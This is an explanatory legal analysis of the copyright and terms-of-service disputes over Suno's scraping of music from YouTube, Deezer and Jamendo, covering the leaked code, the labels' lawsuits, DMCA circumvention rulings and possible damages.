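As an alternative, Jamendo asked for statutory damages, which the law lets a plaintiff win without proving its actual loss. They can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was deliberate. Jamendo would probably struggle to get them for the dataset, because US law generally rules them out when the infringement began before the owner registered the work. The US Copyright Office registered the dataset on 17 June 2026, about three years after Bark's release.

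The complaint also accuses Suno of using Jamendo's tracks to develop "Fugatto and Audio Flamingo", which are Nvidia's models. Jamendo's lawyers seem to have copied the sentence by mistake from the complaint they filed against Nvidia a week earlier.

The leak gave Jamendo another possible piece of evidence. The logged hours imply an average of four minutes a track, which fits the dataset. Bogdanov's *The MTG-Jamendo dataset for music auto-tagging* says it consists of full songs. Suno may therefore have used the whole dataset, while the 919 hours listed for Bark would be only a quarter of it. This is an inference, since any 55,600 songs of ordinary length from Jamendo's website would produce about the same total. Where the songs came from matters to the contract claims, because the research-only notice applied to people who downloaded the dataset and the website's terms applied to people who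 took songs from the site.

Jamendo amended its complaint against Suno in late July, shortly after the leak, and withdrew the case on 13 August. Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno* notes that the withdrawal left Jamendo free to sue again, and that Jamendo gave no reason and mentioned no settlement in its notice. Suno had not yet filed an answer.

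It is unclear whether the amended complaint used the leaked code, but Jamendo had another reason to amend. In June it had told the court that it would add a claim over its larger database of tracks once the Copyright Office registered the database. The office did so on 10 July, according to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026).

The registration may also explain the withdrawal. On 2 September, ABC Bourse's *Winamp Group accélère ses actions aux États-Unis contre NVIDIA* (2026) reported that Winamp Group said the reasons were procedural and Jamendo would soon file a fuller complaint. An owner normally has to register a US copyright claim before suing over it, and judges disagree about whether an amended complaint can fix a late registration. Starting a new case avoids the problem. Jamendo did this with Nvidia in October, dropping its first suit and filing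 another three days later that relied on both registrations.

Winamp Group also said that Jamendo had identified six other companies that used its music or data to develop AI, and that it would rather sell licences for past and future use than go to court. Searches up to early December found no new complaint against Suno and no licence announcement.

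## Did the scraping break the services' terms, and who could enforce them?

YouTube's terms of service almost certainly forbade what Suno did on the site, but YouTube would struggle to win much in court. It would have to show that the downloading caused it a loss, and a federal judge in California has ruled that a website cannot use its terms to control the copying of material it does not own. Deezer's position is less clear, because it is not known how Suno got the audio logged under Deezer's name.

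### What the terms forbid

The US version of YouTube's *Terms of Service* (15 December 2023) lets people watch and listen for personal, non-commercial use. It forbids downloading unless YouTube offers the download or gives written permission, which in some cases must also come from the rights holders. It also bans access by "robots, botnets or scrapers" without written permission, except by public search engines, and bans bypassing features that restrict copying. The wording on downloads and automated access was the same in April 2021, so the rules probably did not change during the period the leaked code appears to cover.

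Suno admits that it downloaded YouTube audio with yt-dlp, and it used recordings to build a product it sells. This clearly broke YouTube's terms unless YouTube gave permission, which nobody has suggested.

It is harder to tell which Deezer rules applied at the time of Suno's scraping, because searches found no version from 2023 or 2024. Deezer's terms for people who subscribe through a partner company, as they stood in September 2025, allowed only private listening. Subscribers could save songs temporarily inside the app but could not otherwise download them, bypass the technical protection on the files, or copy works to train AI models. The AI rule may be newer than Suno's scraping, but if the earlier terms also allowed only private listening, that limit would be enough to rule out building a commercial training set.

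### Did Suno agree to YouTube's terms?

A site's terms bind only people who have accepted them. Anyone who opens an account normally clicks to accept the terms, which American lawyers call a click-wrap contract. A visitor can also accept terms just by using the site, called a browse-wrap contract, but courts are more sceptical of those. YouTube lets people play videos without an account, and no report has established whether Suno's software was logged in.

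Two 2024 rulings from the federal court for Northern California bear on this question. Both involve Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. YouTube's terms require lawsuits to go to the state or federal courts of Santa Clara County, which is in the Northern California district.

In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta, which had sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram. McCarthy's *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* explains that Chen read Meta's terms as covering only "users", meaning account holders, and found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta had argued that every visitor is a user because every visit sends a request to its servers, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*. But Meta had removed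 a clause in Facebook's 2009 terms that expressly covered people without accounts. Chen also doubted that the accounts Bright Data once kept for marketing turned its logged-out scraping into "use" of the service. Suno could make the same argument about any ordinary Google accounts its staff had.

YouTube drafted its terms more carefully than Meta did. It tells anyone who does not accept its terms not to use the service. It also states that the terms still bind people whose accounts it has closed when they watch without an account, which makes it hard to argue that the terms cover only account holders.

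The second ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2024), came in May in a suit against Bright Data by X Corp., the owner of X, formerly Twitter. Judge William Alsup held that X's terms bound Bright Data even if it had closed its accounts, because it knew what the terms prohibited and kept scraping. He noted that casual visitors would often not be bound, because a website must usually give them clear notice and get some definite sign of agreement, but that a sophisticated company that actually knew the terms could not escape them.

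To use that reasoning against Suno, YouTube would need evidence that someone at Suno knew about the ban. Suno would have difficulty claiming ignorance after April 2024, when YouTube's chief executive publicly called this kind of downloading a clear violation. To prove that Suno knew in 2023, YouTube might need internal messages, though engineers who chose a special tool to save YouTube audio probably knew that YouTube did not want them to.

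### The Bright Data proxies

Music Business Worldwide reported that the leaked code indicated Suno used proxies from Bright Data to scrape songs from YouTube. A proxy relays the customer's request, so the website receives the proxy's internet address instead of the customer's. Websites often limit how much each address can fetch, but a customer who spreads requests over many proxies looks like many visitors, each within the limit.

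Proxies have ordinary uses, such as privacy, and using one does not in itself break the law. They could still help YouTube show what Suno knew. In a later ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup (2024) found it plausible that Bright Data had deceived X by rotating through millions of addresses to get past X's limits, and that it knew X had withdrawn permission. X had alleged that it caught and blocked accounts linked to Bright Data, and that the company then came back. There is no public evidence that YouTube had blocked Suno in that way, so the proxies are weaker evidence of what Suno knew.

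YouTube could also consider suing Bright Data. X accused the company of inducing its customers to break X's terms, and Alsup let that claim proceed where it concerned access to X's servers.

Music Business Worldwide's report includes no comment from Bright Data, and none has appeared elsewhere. After its win over Meta, Bright Data (2024) said that it scrapes only public data visible without logging in. That statement predates the leak by two and a half years and describes the company's own scraping, which may differ from what customers do through its proxies.

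### What could YouTube recover?

California law governs YouTube's terms, and under it a breach of contract that caused no damage gives no claim. X's case over access to its servers initially failed on this point in May 2024, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that X had given no facts to support its assertion that scraping reduced its server capacity.

X tried again, alleging that scrapers made up 3 to 5 percent of its traffic but 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site. It alleged that it had to buy 10 to 20 percent more server capacity to cope, at a cost of over $100 million a year. It also claimed lost fees, because it sells automated access to its data. In November 2024 Alsup let the claim proceed on both the server costs and the lost fees, without deciding whether the figures were right.

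YouTube would find it hard to make a similar claim about Suno. At 128 kilobits per second, a common quality for online audio, the roughly 266,000 hours in the two YouTube datasets come to about 15 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. Even if all of the more than 100 million music files that Suno reports had come from YouTube, at 3.4 minutes each, the total would be about 330 terabytes, still a tiny load for a service of YouTube's size. A claim for lost fees looks no better, because YouTube is not known to sell bulk copies of songs and would probably need the labels' agreement to do so.

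A court could also order Suno to stop scraping YouTube. This might be worth more to YouTube than damages, but it would not remove what Suno's models have already learned. Copyright owners have much more to gain from suing, because they can seek statutory damages without proving a loss.

YouTube may also have waited too long to bring a contract claim over the old downloads, though the claim was probably never worth much. Its terms give both sides one year to sue after a claim arises. If the downloads date from 2023 and 2024, that year had run out by the end of 2025. California courts sometimes count instead from when the injured party could first have discovered a hidden breach. But the labels publicly accused Suno of ripping YouTube in September 2025, and more than a year has passed since then. Counting from the leak would give YouTube until July 2027, but it would have to explain why the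 labels' accusation had not alerted it.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even if YouTube had a valid contract and a real loss, US copyright law could still defeat its claim. Copyright is federal law, while contracts fall under state law, and federal law prevails where the two conflict. Under this rule, called preemption, a contract claim that in effect only restricts copying can fail.

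The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright, but courts disagree about whether contract rights can be equivalent. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that they can, according to Rub (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*. Many other courts consider contract rights too different from copyright to be equivalent, and the appeals court that covers California leans that way. In the New York case, Genius, which also appears in Suno's code, lost a suit against Google for taking lyrics from its pages in breach of its terms. If Google sued a company for scraping YouTube, the company could cite that ruling in its defense.

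In X's case, Alsup instead asked whether enforcing the terms would undermine copyright law, regardless of whether the rights are equivalent. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X use the posts but not stop others from using them. X was trying to get the power to stop them by banning scraping. Alsup saw three conflicts with copyright law. The ban overrode users' right to decide who could copy their posts, prohibited copying that fair use would allow, and restricted the use of facts, which copyright leaves free for everyone.

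Much of this applies to YouTube, whose terms also leave ownership with uploaders, give YouTube only a non-exclusive licence and ban downloads, with no exception for fair use. The conflict with fair use matters most here because fair use is Suno's main defence. If a court accepts that defence, YouTube would be using a contract to punish copying that copyright law permits. If a court rejects it, the labels can already recover for the same copying under copyright law.

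YouTube could reasonably reply that songs are not plain facts, and that its ban supports the labels' wish that Suno not copy their recordings. It could also reasonably distinguish itself from X, which Alsup described as happy to allow copying "so long as it gets paid". But an owner who did want AI companies to download its songs from YouTube would still need YouTube's permission, which is the kind of control Alsup objected to.

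Rub, a law professor who favours Alsup's approach, thinks websites will find it much harder to get around than Chen's. A company can rewrite terms that don't cover logged-out visitors, but rewriting won't help if federal law overrides the ban on scraping. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* says this could affect the many companies whose terms now prohibit scraping to train AI.

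Rub also doubts that the ruling will settle the question. Other judges do not have to follow it, and LinkedIn won an earlier scraping case by enforcing its user agreement. When X tried again in November 2024, Alsup again rejected its claims over copying and selling data but allowed those over access to its servers. If other judges make the same distinction, YouTube could sue over the use of its computers, where its loss is small, but not over the use of the songs, which made the scraping valuable to Suno. Google avoided this problem in its suit against SerpApi by relying on a federal statute.

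### Why labels and artists cannot sue over the terms

The contract that Suno may have broken is between YouTube and each visitor, so normally only YouTube, not the labels or artists, could enforce it against Suno. American law makes an exception for outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit. A label could cite the rule that some downloads require the rights holder's permission, but nothing in the terms gives rights holders the power to enforce it. Artists who upload their own songs have a contract with YouTube, but that does not give them a contract with Suno.

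The terms still help artists, because Suno can't claim that they agreed to the downloading when they uploaded their songs. Uploaders license other users to play their videos through YouTube, but YouTube specifies that this gives no right to use the material "independent of the Service".

Breaking a website's terms is separate from breaking the law. A program that downloads a 1910 recording from YouTube breaks the site's terms but doesn't infringe copyright, because the recording's US copyright has expired. Copying a new song from a site that has no terms can still infringe copyright, even though there is no contract to breach. In the LinkedIn case, judges sided with the scraper, hiQ Labs, on the federal anti-hacking law, McCarthy recounts, but Chen later ruled that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn.

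Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025) mentions that YouTube's terms prohibit stream ripping, but this ban is background in the labels' dispute with Suno. Their circumvention claim rests on copyright law, so they do not have to show that Suno agreed to YouTube's terms.

### The European opt-out

Deezer is a French company, and European law has a copyright exception that the United States lacks. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone, including a business, copy works for text and data mining (using computers to find patterns in large amounts of material) if they have lawful access to those works. Lawyers disagree about how far the exception covers training an AI system that makes new songs.

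Rights holders can opt out of the copyright exception for data mining. GEMA (2023), the German collecting society equivalent to Sacem, explained in its opt-out notice that commercial mining is lawful only as long as the rights holder has not reserved the right. A reservation removes the exception for everyone, so unlicensed copying becomes ordinary infringement. Unlike terms of service, it needs no acceptance, so it would not matter whether Suno ever had a Deezer account.

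Deezer includes such a reservation in its terms, covering its site, its app and all their content. It closely follows a model clause that SNE (2023), the French publishers' association, issued in May 2023. If Deezer adapted that clause, its reservation dates from that spring or later, and some of Suno's scraping may have come first. The association cited a French rule that lets owners opt out through a website's terms of use, but its model also includes a short machine-readable marker. The directive gives machine-readable notices as its example for online material, and it is still disputed whether ordinary sentences are enough. Deezer tries to settle the point by stating that its reservation applies even without such a marker.

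A larger difficulty is that the right to opt out belongs to rights holders, and Deezer licenses most of its music from others. Some rights holders have issued their own opt-outs. Sony Music's *AI Usage Terms* withdraws all of Sony's content from text and data mining and explicitly mentions EU law, so whether Deezer could opt out for Sony's recordings may not matter.

The mining exception also changes what YouTube can forbid in Europe. The European version of YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2022) allows downloads and automated access where "permitted by applicable law", a phrase missing from the American version. A company whose copying falls within the exception would therefore not break the rules against downloading and automated access. The ban on bypassing YouTube's protections has no such allowance.

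European law may not cover Suno's scraping. Copyright applies country by country, and Suno, an American company, may have made all its copies on computers in the United States. A contract claim by Deezer could also end up in the United States. Deezer's terms for partner subscribers send disputes to the courts of the customer's home country, under that country's law, so Deezer could face the same argument that copyright law overrides contracts. If Suno took only Deezer's free previews, the subscriber terms might not apply.

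### Has any service sued Suno over its terms?

Neither YouTube nor Deezer is known to have brought such a claim. Among the sources named in the code, only Jamendo is known to have done so, in the suit it filed before the leak.

Jamendo would have had to show that Suno accepted its website's terms and the licence on its dataset, and Suno could have argued that copyright law overrode them. The rulings from New York and California would not have bound the Massachusetts court. Jamendo had a better case than YouTube for showing loss, because it sells licences for commercial use and could point to a price that Suno had not paid. Jamendo withdrew the suit before the court considered any of these questions.

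## How did the record labels respond?

Press coverage of the labels' lawsuits contains no public statements about the leak from Universal, Sony, Warner, their trade body the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), or associations of independent labels. Any of them may have commented elsewhere. Universal and Sony filed an expanded complaint against Suno about six weeks after the leak and a second lawsuit in September, but both stemmed from requests they had made to the court before July 2026.

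The two companies probably learned little from the leak, because their experts had already seen Suno's code. According to UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026), the experts first inspected the source code on 26 February 2025 and the training data on 15 April 2025. They worked under court-approved confidentiality rules. Those rules may also have discouraged public comment, because a label that discussed the leaked files could have seemed to confirm what its experts had seen.

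### The June 2024 lawsuit

The RIAA wrote to Suno on 25 April 2024, telling it to stop copying the labels' recordings and to list everything it had used to build its models. Suno (2026) told the court that the RIAA had also demanded an account of all Suno's revenue and had not promised to keep the training data private. Suno refused, and Universal, Sony and Warner sued on 24 June. They also sued Udio, a rival song generator. *Record Labels Sue Generative AI Companies for Copyright Infringement*, by the labels' law firm Hueston Hennigan, describes the two cases as the first that record labels had brought against AI companies over their recordings.

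At that point the labels could not see Suno's data, so they looked for traces of their recordings in its songs. To test for Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", they gave Suno the original lyrics and a description of 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer. Suno produced 29 songs in the style of the original, and one had the rhythm of the original's chorus and the melodic shape of "go Johnny, go, go".

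That is good evidence that Suno's model had learned the tune, but weaker evidence that it had trained on Berry's record, because it could have learned the same melody from a cover version. In another of the labels' examples, a Suno song opened with the producer CashMoneyAP's spoken signature, although the prompt had not mentioned him. This example avoids the problem, because a model could hardly learn that sound without training on recordings that contain it.

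The labels used such tests to compile what they called an illustrative list of 560 recordings. The original list also included recordings owned by Warner, which has since left the case. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment use the resemblances only as evidence of copying. They do not currently claim that Suno's songs themselves infringe their rights.

### The two requests before the leak

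On 19 September 2025, the labels asked to add the circumvention claim over Suno's YouTube downloads. Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* links the timing to the AI company Anthropic's recent settlement with authors. The judge in that case had accepted that training an AI model could be fair use, but Anthropic had started from pirated books. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains that the labels hoped to strengthen their case by showing that Suno had also started from pirated material, in its case recordings. Suno opposed the request in October, and the decision came ten months later.

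Meanwhile, the labels were identifying the recordings in Suno's training data. They used audio fingerprinting, in which software makes a compact digital summary of a recording's sound and looks for a match in a reference library. They chose Audible Magic, a software company whose library already contained their recordings. Suno also uses Audible Magic to check audio its customers upload.

The labels' experts spent two weeks in a secure room making fingerprints of Suno's audio files. They then had Audible Magic compare the fingerprints with its library. By 2 January 2026, the comparison had matched Suno's files to millions of recordings from Universal and Sony, with an artist and title for each. These matches were far more useful in court than the leaked totals of hours, which don't identify individual recordings, because a copyright owner has to prove both ownership and copying for every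 work in a lawsuit.

The labels then checked tens of thousands of matches against their ownership records. On 21 May 2026, they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case, which they called a small fraction of what they had found.

Suno argued in its opposition of 4 June that the labels had waited too long. It said they had taken months to explain how they would use Audible Magic, and another four months after getting the results to tell Suno about the new claims. The labels blamed the delay on Suno, which had agreed to the fingerprinting in June 2025 and withdrawn its consent eleven days later. The dates give some support to both sides.

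Suno also objected to the extra work, since the labels would have to produce contracts, some of them decades old, with thousands of artists to prove that they owned 61,026 recordings. Suno wanted a prompt ruling on fair use and told the labels to bring any further claims in a separate lawsuit. Soon afterwards, on 29 June, a New York judge set a helpful precedent for Suno by refusing to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its case against Udio, as Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reported.

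### Judge Saylor's orders of 18 August

Both of the labels' requests were still pending when the leak appeared on 15 July. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV decided them on 18 August, allowing the circumvention claim and refusing the extra recordings.

For the circumvention claim, the labels only had to allege facts that would make a plausible case if true. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* quotes Judge Saylor as finding that they had done so, while leaving open whether Suno had bypassed a protection that the law covers. The labels did not need the leaked files to allege the downloading, because they could rely on what Suno had told them in May 2025, which Saylor noted.

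Saylor wrote that the size of an alleged infringement is no defence, but that adding so many recordings would have "obvious consequences of complexity and delay". He expected to settle most of the case through summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. He wrote that Suno was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use. He added that the labels could sue separately over the other recordings, and that the new case would probably be assigned to him.

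UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment did not mention the leak in the amended complaint they filed on 25 August. In it, they say Suno's scraping became public in September 2025, when the music publishers' trade body ICMP shared evidence with Billboard.

The complaint may omit the leak because the labels filed an old draft with few changes. They had drafted this claim for their September 2025 request, and much of the complaint was out of date by the time they filed it. It gives Suno's valuation as about $500 million, less than a tenth of the figure Suno had announced in June. If the labels did reuse the old draft, the omission is little evidence of how useful they thought the leak was.

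### The second suit

On 18 September, Universal and Sony followed Saylor's suggestion and sued over 60,202 further recordings. That is 824 fewer than they had tried to add to the first case, and it is unclear why. As in the first suit, they accuse Suno of copying the recordings and of circumventing YouTube's protection.

PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) summarises the labels' evidence without mentioning the leak. The labels cite their inspection results, Suno's 2024 admission about tens of millions of recordings, and Deezer's July 2026 report that AI songs had passed half of its daily uploads. They therefore updated their evidence after the leak, at least on AI songs' share of the market. The summary does not show whether the leak appears elsewhere in the complaint.

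Sony had taken the same step against Udio two months earlier. On 20 July, five days after the leak, it filed a second suit over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Sony was responding to the New York judge's refusal of 29 June rather than to the news about Suno.

Suno answered the second suit on 20 October. PayAuthors reports that Suno again relied on fair use and said it did not know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings. Suno also accused the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

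Suno also argues in its defence that the labels sued too late. US copyright claims expire after three years, and Suno began collecting recordings in 2023, so it may have made some of the copies more than three years before the second suit. Many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying or should have. The labels can say that they identified these recordings only in January 2026. But they told the court in May that they had suspected large-scale copying when Suno launched in July 2023, more than three years before the second suit. Suno can use that statement against them, though a general suspicion is different from knowing what Suno had copied.

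### The dispute over v6

The second suit also challenges v6, the models Suno had released on 9 September with Warner, BMG and the music distributor Believe. Suno retired its older models the same day. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said the training data for v6 included nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*.

The labels say Suno used their recordings indirectly. Their theory relies on knowledge distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older model's output. Suppose an older model learned soul singing from thousands of Universal records. A new model trained on the older model's soul songs could learn much of the same style, even if its developers never trained it on a Universal record.

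The theory starts from Suno's statement that its v6 models had learned partly from users' interactions with its service, as reported in Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). The labels take these interactions to mean songs that the old models generated, along with signals about which ones people liked. They call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". 葉's *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (2026) adds that they accuse Suno of laundering its earlier infringement.

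Suno called the accusations fundamentally flawed in fact and law. It said it had trained v6 on licensed music from its partners, on interactions that included users' contributions and preferences, and on what its team had learned. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, treats this as confirmation that Suno trained v6 on the older models' songs. That reading is plausible, but "contributions" could also mean lyrics or recordings that users uploaded.

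Even if the labels are right about the training, their legal argument is difficult, because the law allows imitation of a recording's sound. If the old models' songs contain none of the labels' recorded sounds, Suno did not copy the labels' recordings again by training v6 on those songs. The "poisoned tree" idea comes from American criminal procedure, where courts can exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no general rule that makes everything that results from an illegal copy illegal.

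The allegation could still greatly affect what a court orders Suno to do. The labels want the court to stop Suno from using their recordings, but Suno has already retired the models it trained on them directly, so an order covering only those models would change little. If the labels can show that v6 depends on the original copying, they have a better argument for an order that affects Suno's current product, or for a share of the profits from it.

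### Suno's request for a pause

On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises Suno's argument that the two cases involve the same facts and defences, so the first ruling may settle much of the second. Saylor's August order had mentioned a possible pause. No decision on the request has surfaced.

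Suno told the labels to file a separate suit, then asked the judge to put that suit on hold. Both requests help Suno get a ruling on fair use while the first case covers only 560 recordings. Universal and Sony, by contrast, benefit from an active claim over 60,202 recordings, which gives them more power in settlement talks.

The first case has also slowed down. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a decisive ruling on fair use that summer. Under the timetable Saylor set on 30 October, the two sides had until 20 November to gather facts about the circumvention claim, and their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027. Dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial, are due on 22 June 2027. Unless the schedule changes again, a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half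 of 2027.

### How much could Suno have to pay?

The labels are asking for up to $150,000 for each recording. At the maximum, the 560 recordings in the first suit would cost Suno $84 million, and the 60,202 in the second would cost about $9.03 billion. The second figure is more than one and a half times Suno's $5.4 billion valuation.

These are maximum statutory damages, and Suno would owe them only if it lost on several issues. If Saylor finds that the training was fair use, the labels get nothing for the copying. If the labels win, the award depends partly on whether the infringement was innocent, ordinary or deliberate, because the law sets different limits for each.

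| Amount per recording | When it applies | First suit (560) | Second suit (60,202) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $200 | Lowest award for innocent infringement | $112,000 | $12.0 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for deliberate infringement | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

Suno says any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the award to $200 a recording, according to Music Business Worldwide. That looks optimistic, since the labels put copyright notices on the recordings they upload to YouTube. The labels also quote an early investor, Antonio Rodriguez, who called lawsuits from music labels "the risk we had to underwrite". His remark suggests that people around Suno expected a legal fight, though a company can expect one and still honestly believe that it is acting legally.

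Anthropic's settlement gives a more realistic sense of scale. The company paid $1.5 billion for roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each. At that rate, Suno would pay about $181 million for the 60,202 recordings. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic settled after a judge had found the training itself lawful, and a hit record may be worth more than an average book.

The circumvention claim carries separate damages of up to $2,500 for each act. If Suno bypassed YouTube's protection once for every recording in the second suit, that would add at most $151 million. This is much less than $9 billion, but the labels argue that fair use is no defence to circumvention, so they could still seek this money if they lost the copying claim.

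The large totals are useful to the labels even if no court awards them. Complete Music Update reports that Universal and Sony hoped the threat of a $9 billion bill would push Suno to settle, buy licences and probably change its business.

### Warner's deal with Suno

Warner had settled with Suno in November 2025, eight months before the leak, and licensed its music to the company. It formally left the lawsuit in January 2026. Suno agreed to replace its older models, limit downloads, and let Warner's artists choose whether users could generate songs with their voices and likenesses. The download limits took effect on 3 September 2026. Customers can download 20 songs a month on the $8 plan and 60 on the $24 plan. Suno's new terms also forbid customers from bypassing its download system by "recording or stream ripping". The labels accuse Suno itself of stream ripping from YouTube.

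The price of Warner's licence is not public. Brody told Axios that Suno's agreements with music companies include a share of revenue, but he declined to give the financial terms. Tech Times reported that a musicians' union sued Warner and Universal in June in a separate dispute over who receives such money.

Warner would have had little to gain from criticising Suno in July. The leaked code concerned scraping from before the two companies' settlement, and by July Warner was helping to develop the v6 models and had a financial interest in their success.

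The news about Suno's scraping did not stop other music companies from signing with Suno after the leak. BMG signed on 12 August, four weeks after 404 Media's report, and said the agreement also settled Suno's past use of its works. In April, Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno, but by early September it was supplying music from participating artists for the new models. Neither company is known to have linked its decision to the leak.

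Universal and Sony had also been discussing licences with Suno, but those talks had reportedly stalled by May, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*.

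## Does the leak strengthen the labels' case?

The leak probably does not strengthen the labels' case by much. Universal and Sony already had better evidence of Suno's YouTube downloads than the leaked code provides, and Suno has since admitted the downloads in both lawsuits. The two sides still disagree about whether the downloading was illegal. That depends largely on how YouTube's rolling cipher works, which the published parts of the code do not explain.

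The labels accuse Suno of taking songs from YouTube and of bypassing a technical protection to get them. The leak supports only the first accusation, which Suno no longer disputes. Music Business Worldwide's headline still described the hacked code as "potentially strengthening" the labels' case, and 404 Media wrote that the code confirmed the RIAA's accusation that Suno ripped songs from YouTube.

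### Why it matters how Suno got the songs

Suno defends its copying as fair use, but the circumvention claim concerns how Suno got the files out of YouTube. The labels bring that claim under Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 to stop people from bypassing digital locks.

A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each recording counts as one act, the labels could win at most $1.4 million for the 560 recordings in the first suit, compared with $84 million for the copying. The circumvention claim is probably more valuable to them as a fallback, because it might survive even if Suno wins on fair use.

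Suno's lawyers called the stream-ripping claim "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine", which is their main defence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno urges court to throw out record labels' 'stream-ripping' allegations*. The labels replied that Suno broke the law on circumvention regardless of any fair use defence, according to the same outlet's *Labels fire back at Suno's attempt to dismiss YouTube stream-ripping claims*.

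### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 treats two kinds of lock differently. An access control, such as a password on a subscription site, stops people from reaching a work without going through an approved process. A copy control lets people see or hear the work but stops them from copying it. The law forbids selling tools that defeat either kind, but it forbids bypassing a lock only if the lock controls access. Congress didn't ban bypassing copy controls because ordinary copyright law already covers illegal copying, and some copying is fair use.

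Suno sells songs, not ripping tools, so the labels can win only if the rolling cipher controls access. They say that every YouTube video has one address for the page the viewer opens and another, which the viewer never sees, for the media file that plays on the page. The cipher scrambles the file's address.

Suno argues that anyone can play a song on YouTube for free, so nothing controls access to it. On this view the cipher is at most a copy control, and bypassing it is legal. Suno's lawyers made this point when they told the court that the labels were confusing accessing songs with copying them.

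The labels compare YouTube to a DVD. Film studios encrypt their discs and give the keys only to makers of licensed players. Anyone who buys a disc and a player can watch the film, yet several courts have held that the encryption controls access. The labels also argue that a single technology can control both access and copying.

The labels' own description of the cipher is a weakness in their case. They told the court that YouTube designed it to prevent or inhibit "downloading, copying, or distribution", which sounds like a copy control. Suno can quote this against them, though it would not settle the matter if the cipher also controls access.

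### Judge Hellerstein's ruling on Udio

The same argument came up first in New York, where Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. Suno and Udio share a law firm and have made nearly identical defences. On 15 April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein denied Udio's request to dismiss the circumvention claim.

In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026) found it plausible that YouTube's measures regulate access and that Udio got around them. He did not decide whether the cipher is legally an access control. Udio had argued that YouTube's technology works differently from a DVD's, and Hellerstein wrote that Sony's complaint did not explain the technology well enough to tell whether the difference mattered. Udio can raise the argument again after both sides gather evidence.

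In an answer filed two weeks later, Udio admitted taking training audio from YouTube but argued that downloading publicly available videos is not unlawful (Music Business Worldwide, *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, 2026). In May, Hellerstein applied the same reasoning when he sustained a circumvention claim by independent musicians, who accuse Udio of getting around protections on YouTube and Spotify (MLex, *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians*, 2026).

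### Judge Saylor's ruling on Suno

Judge Saylor reached the same result on 18 August but explained much more of his reasoning. Neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court that covers Massachusetts had interpreted this part of the law, so his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) drew three principles from decisions elsewhere.

Saylor took from the DVD cases the principle that a lock can control access even if many people are allowed through it. One of those cases was against VidAngel, a company that used third-party software to decrypt film discs. VidAngel argued that it could have played the same discs on a licensed player. The appeals court in California answered that permission to play a disc on a licensed player did not include permission to decrypt it by other means.

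A lock does not control access if people can easily reach the work another way. The printer maker Lexmark lost on this point when it sued a company whose chips let other firms' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. Lexmark said its cartridge check protected the printer's software, but anyone who bought the printer could read that software from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none.

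A person who goes through the approved process without permission has not bypassed it. In an earlier New York case, a company entered a rival's website with someone else's password. The judge held that this was not circumvention because the company had used the password in the normal way, even though it had no right to.

Suno relied on the Lexmark case to argue that YouTube does not control access to songs that anyone can stream for free. Saylor was not persuaded. He thought it reasonable to infer that YouTube's player has to unscramble the file's address before it can play a song. If so, free streaming also goes through the cipher, though viewers don't notice it. He observed that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

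This is bad for Suno's main argument, but Saylor assumed that the labels' factual claims were true. He did not decide how YouTube's player accesses the file. If the evidence showed YouTube also sent the same files to some devices without the cipher, Suno could return to the Lexmark argument.

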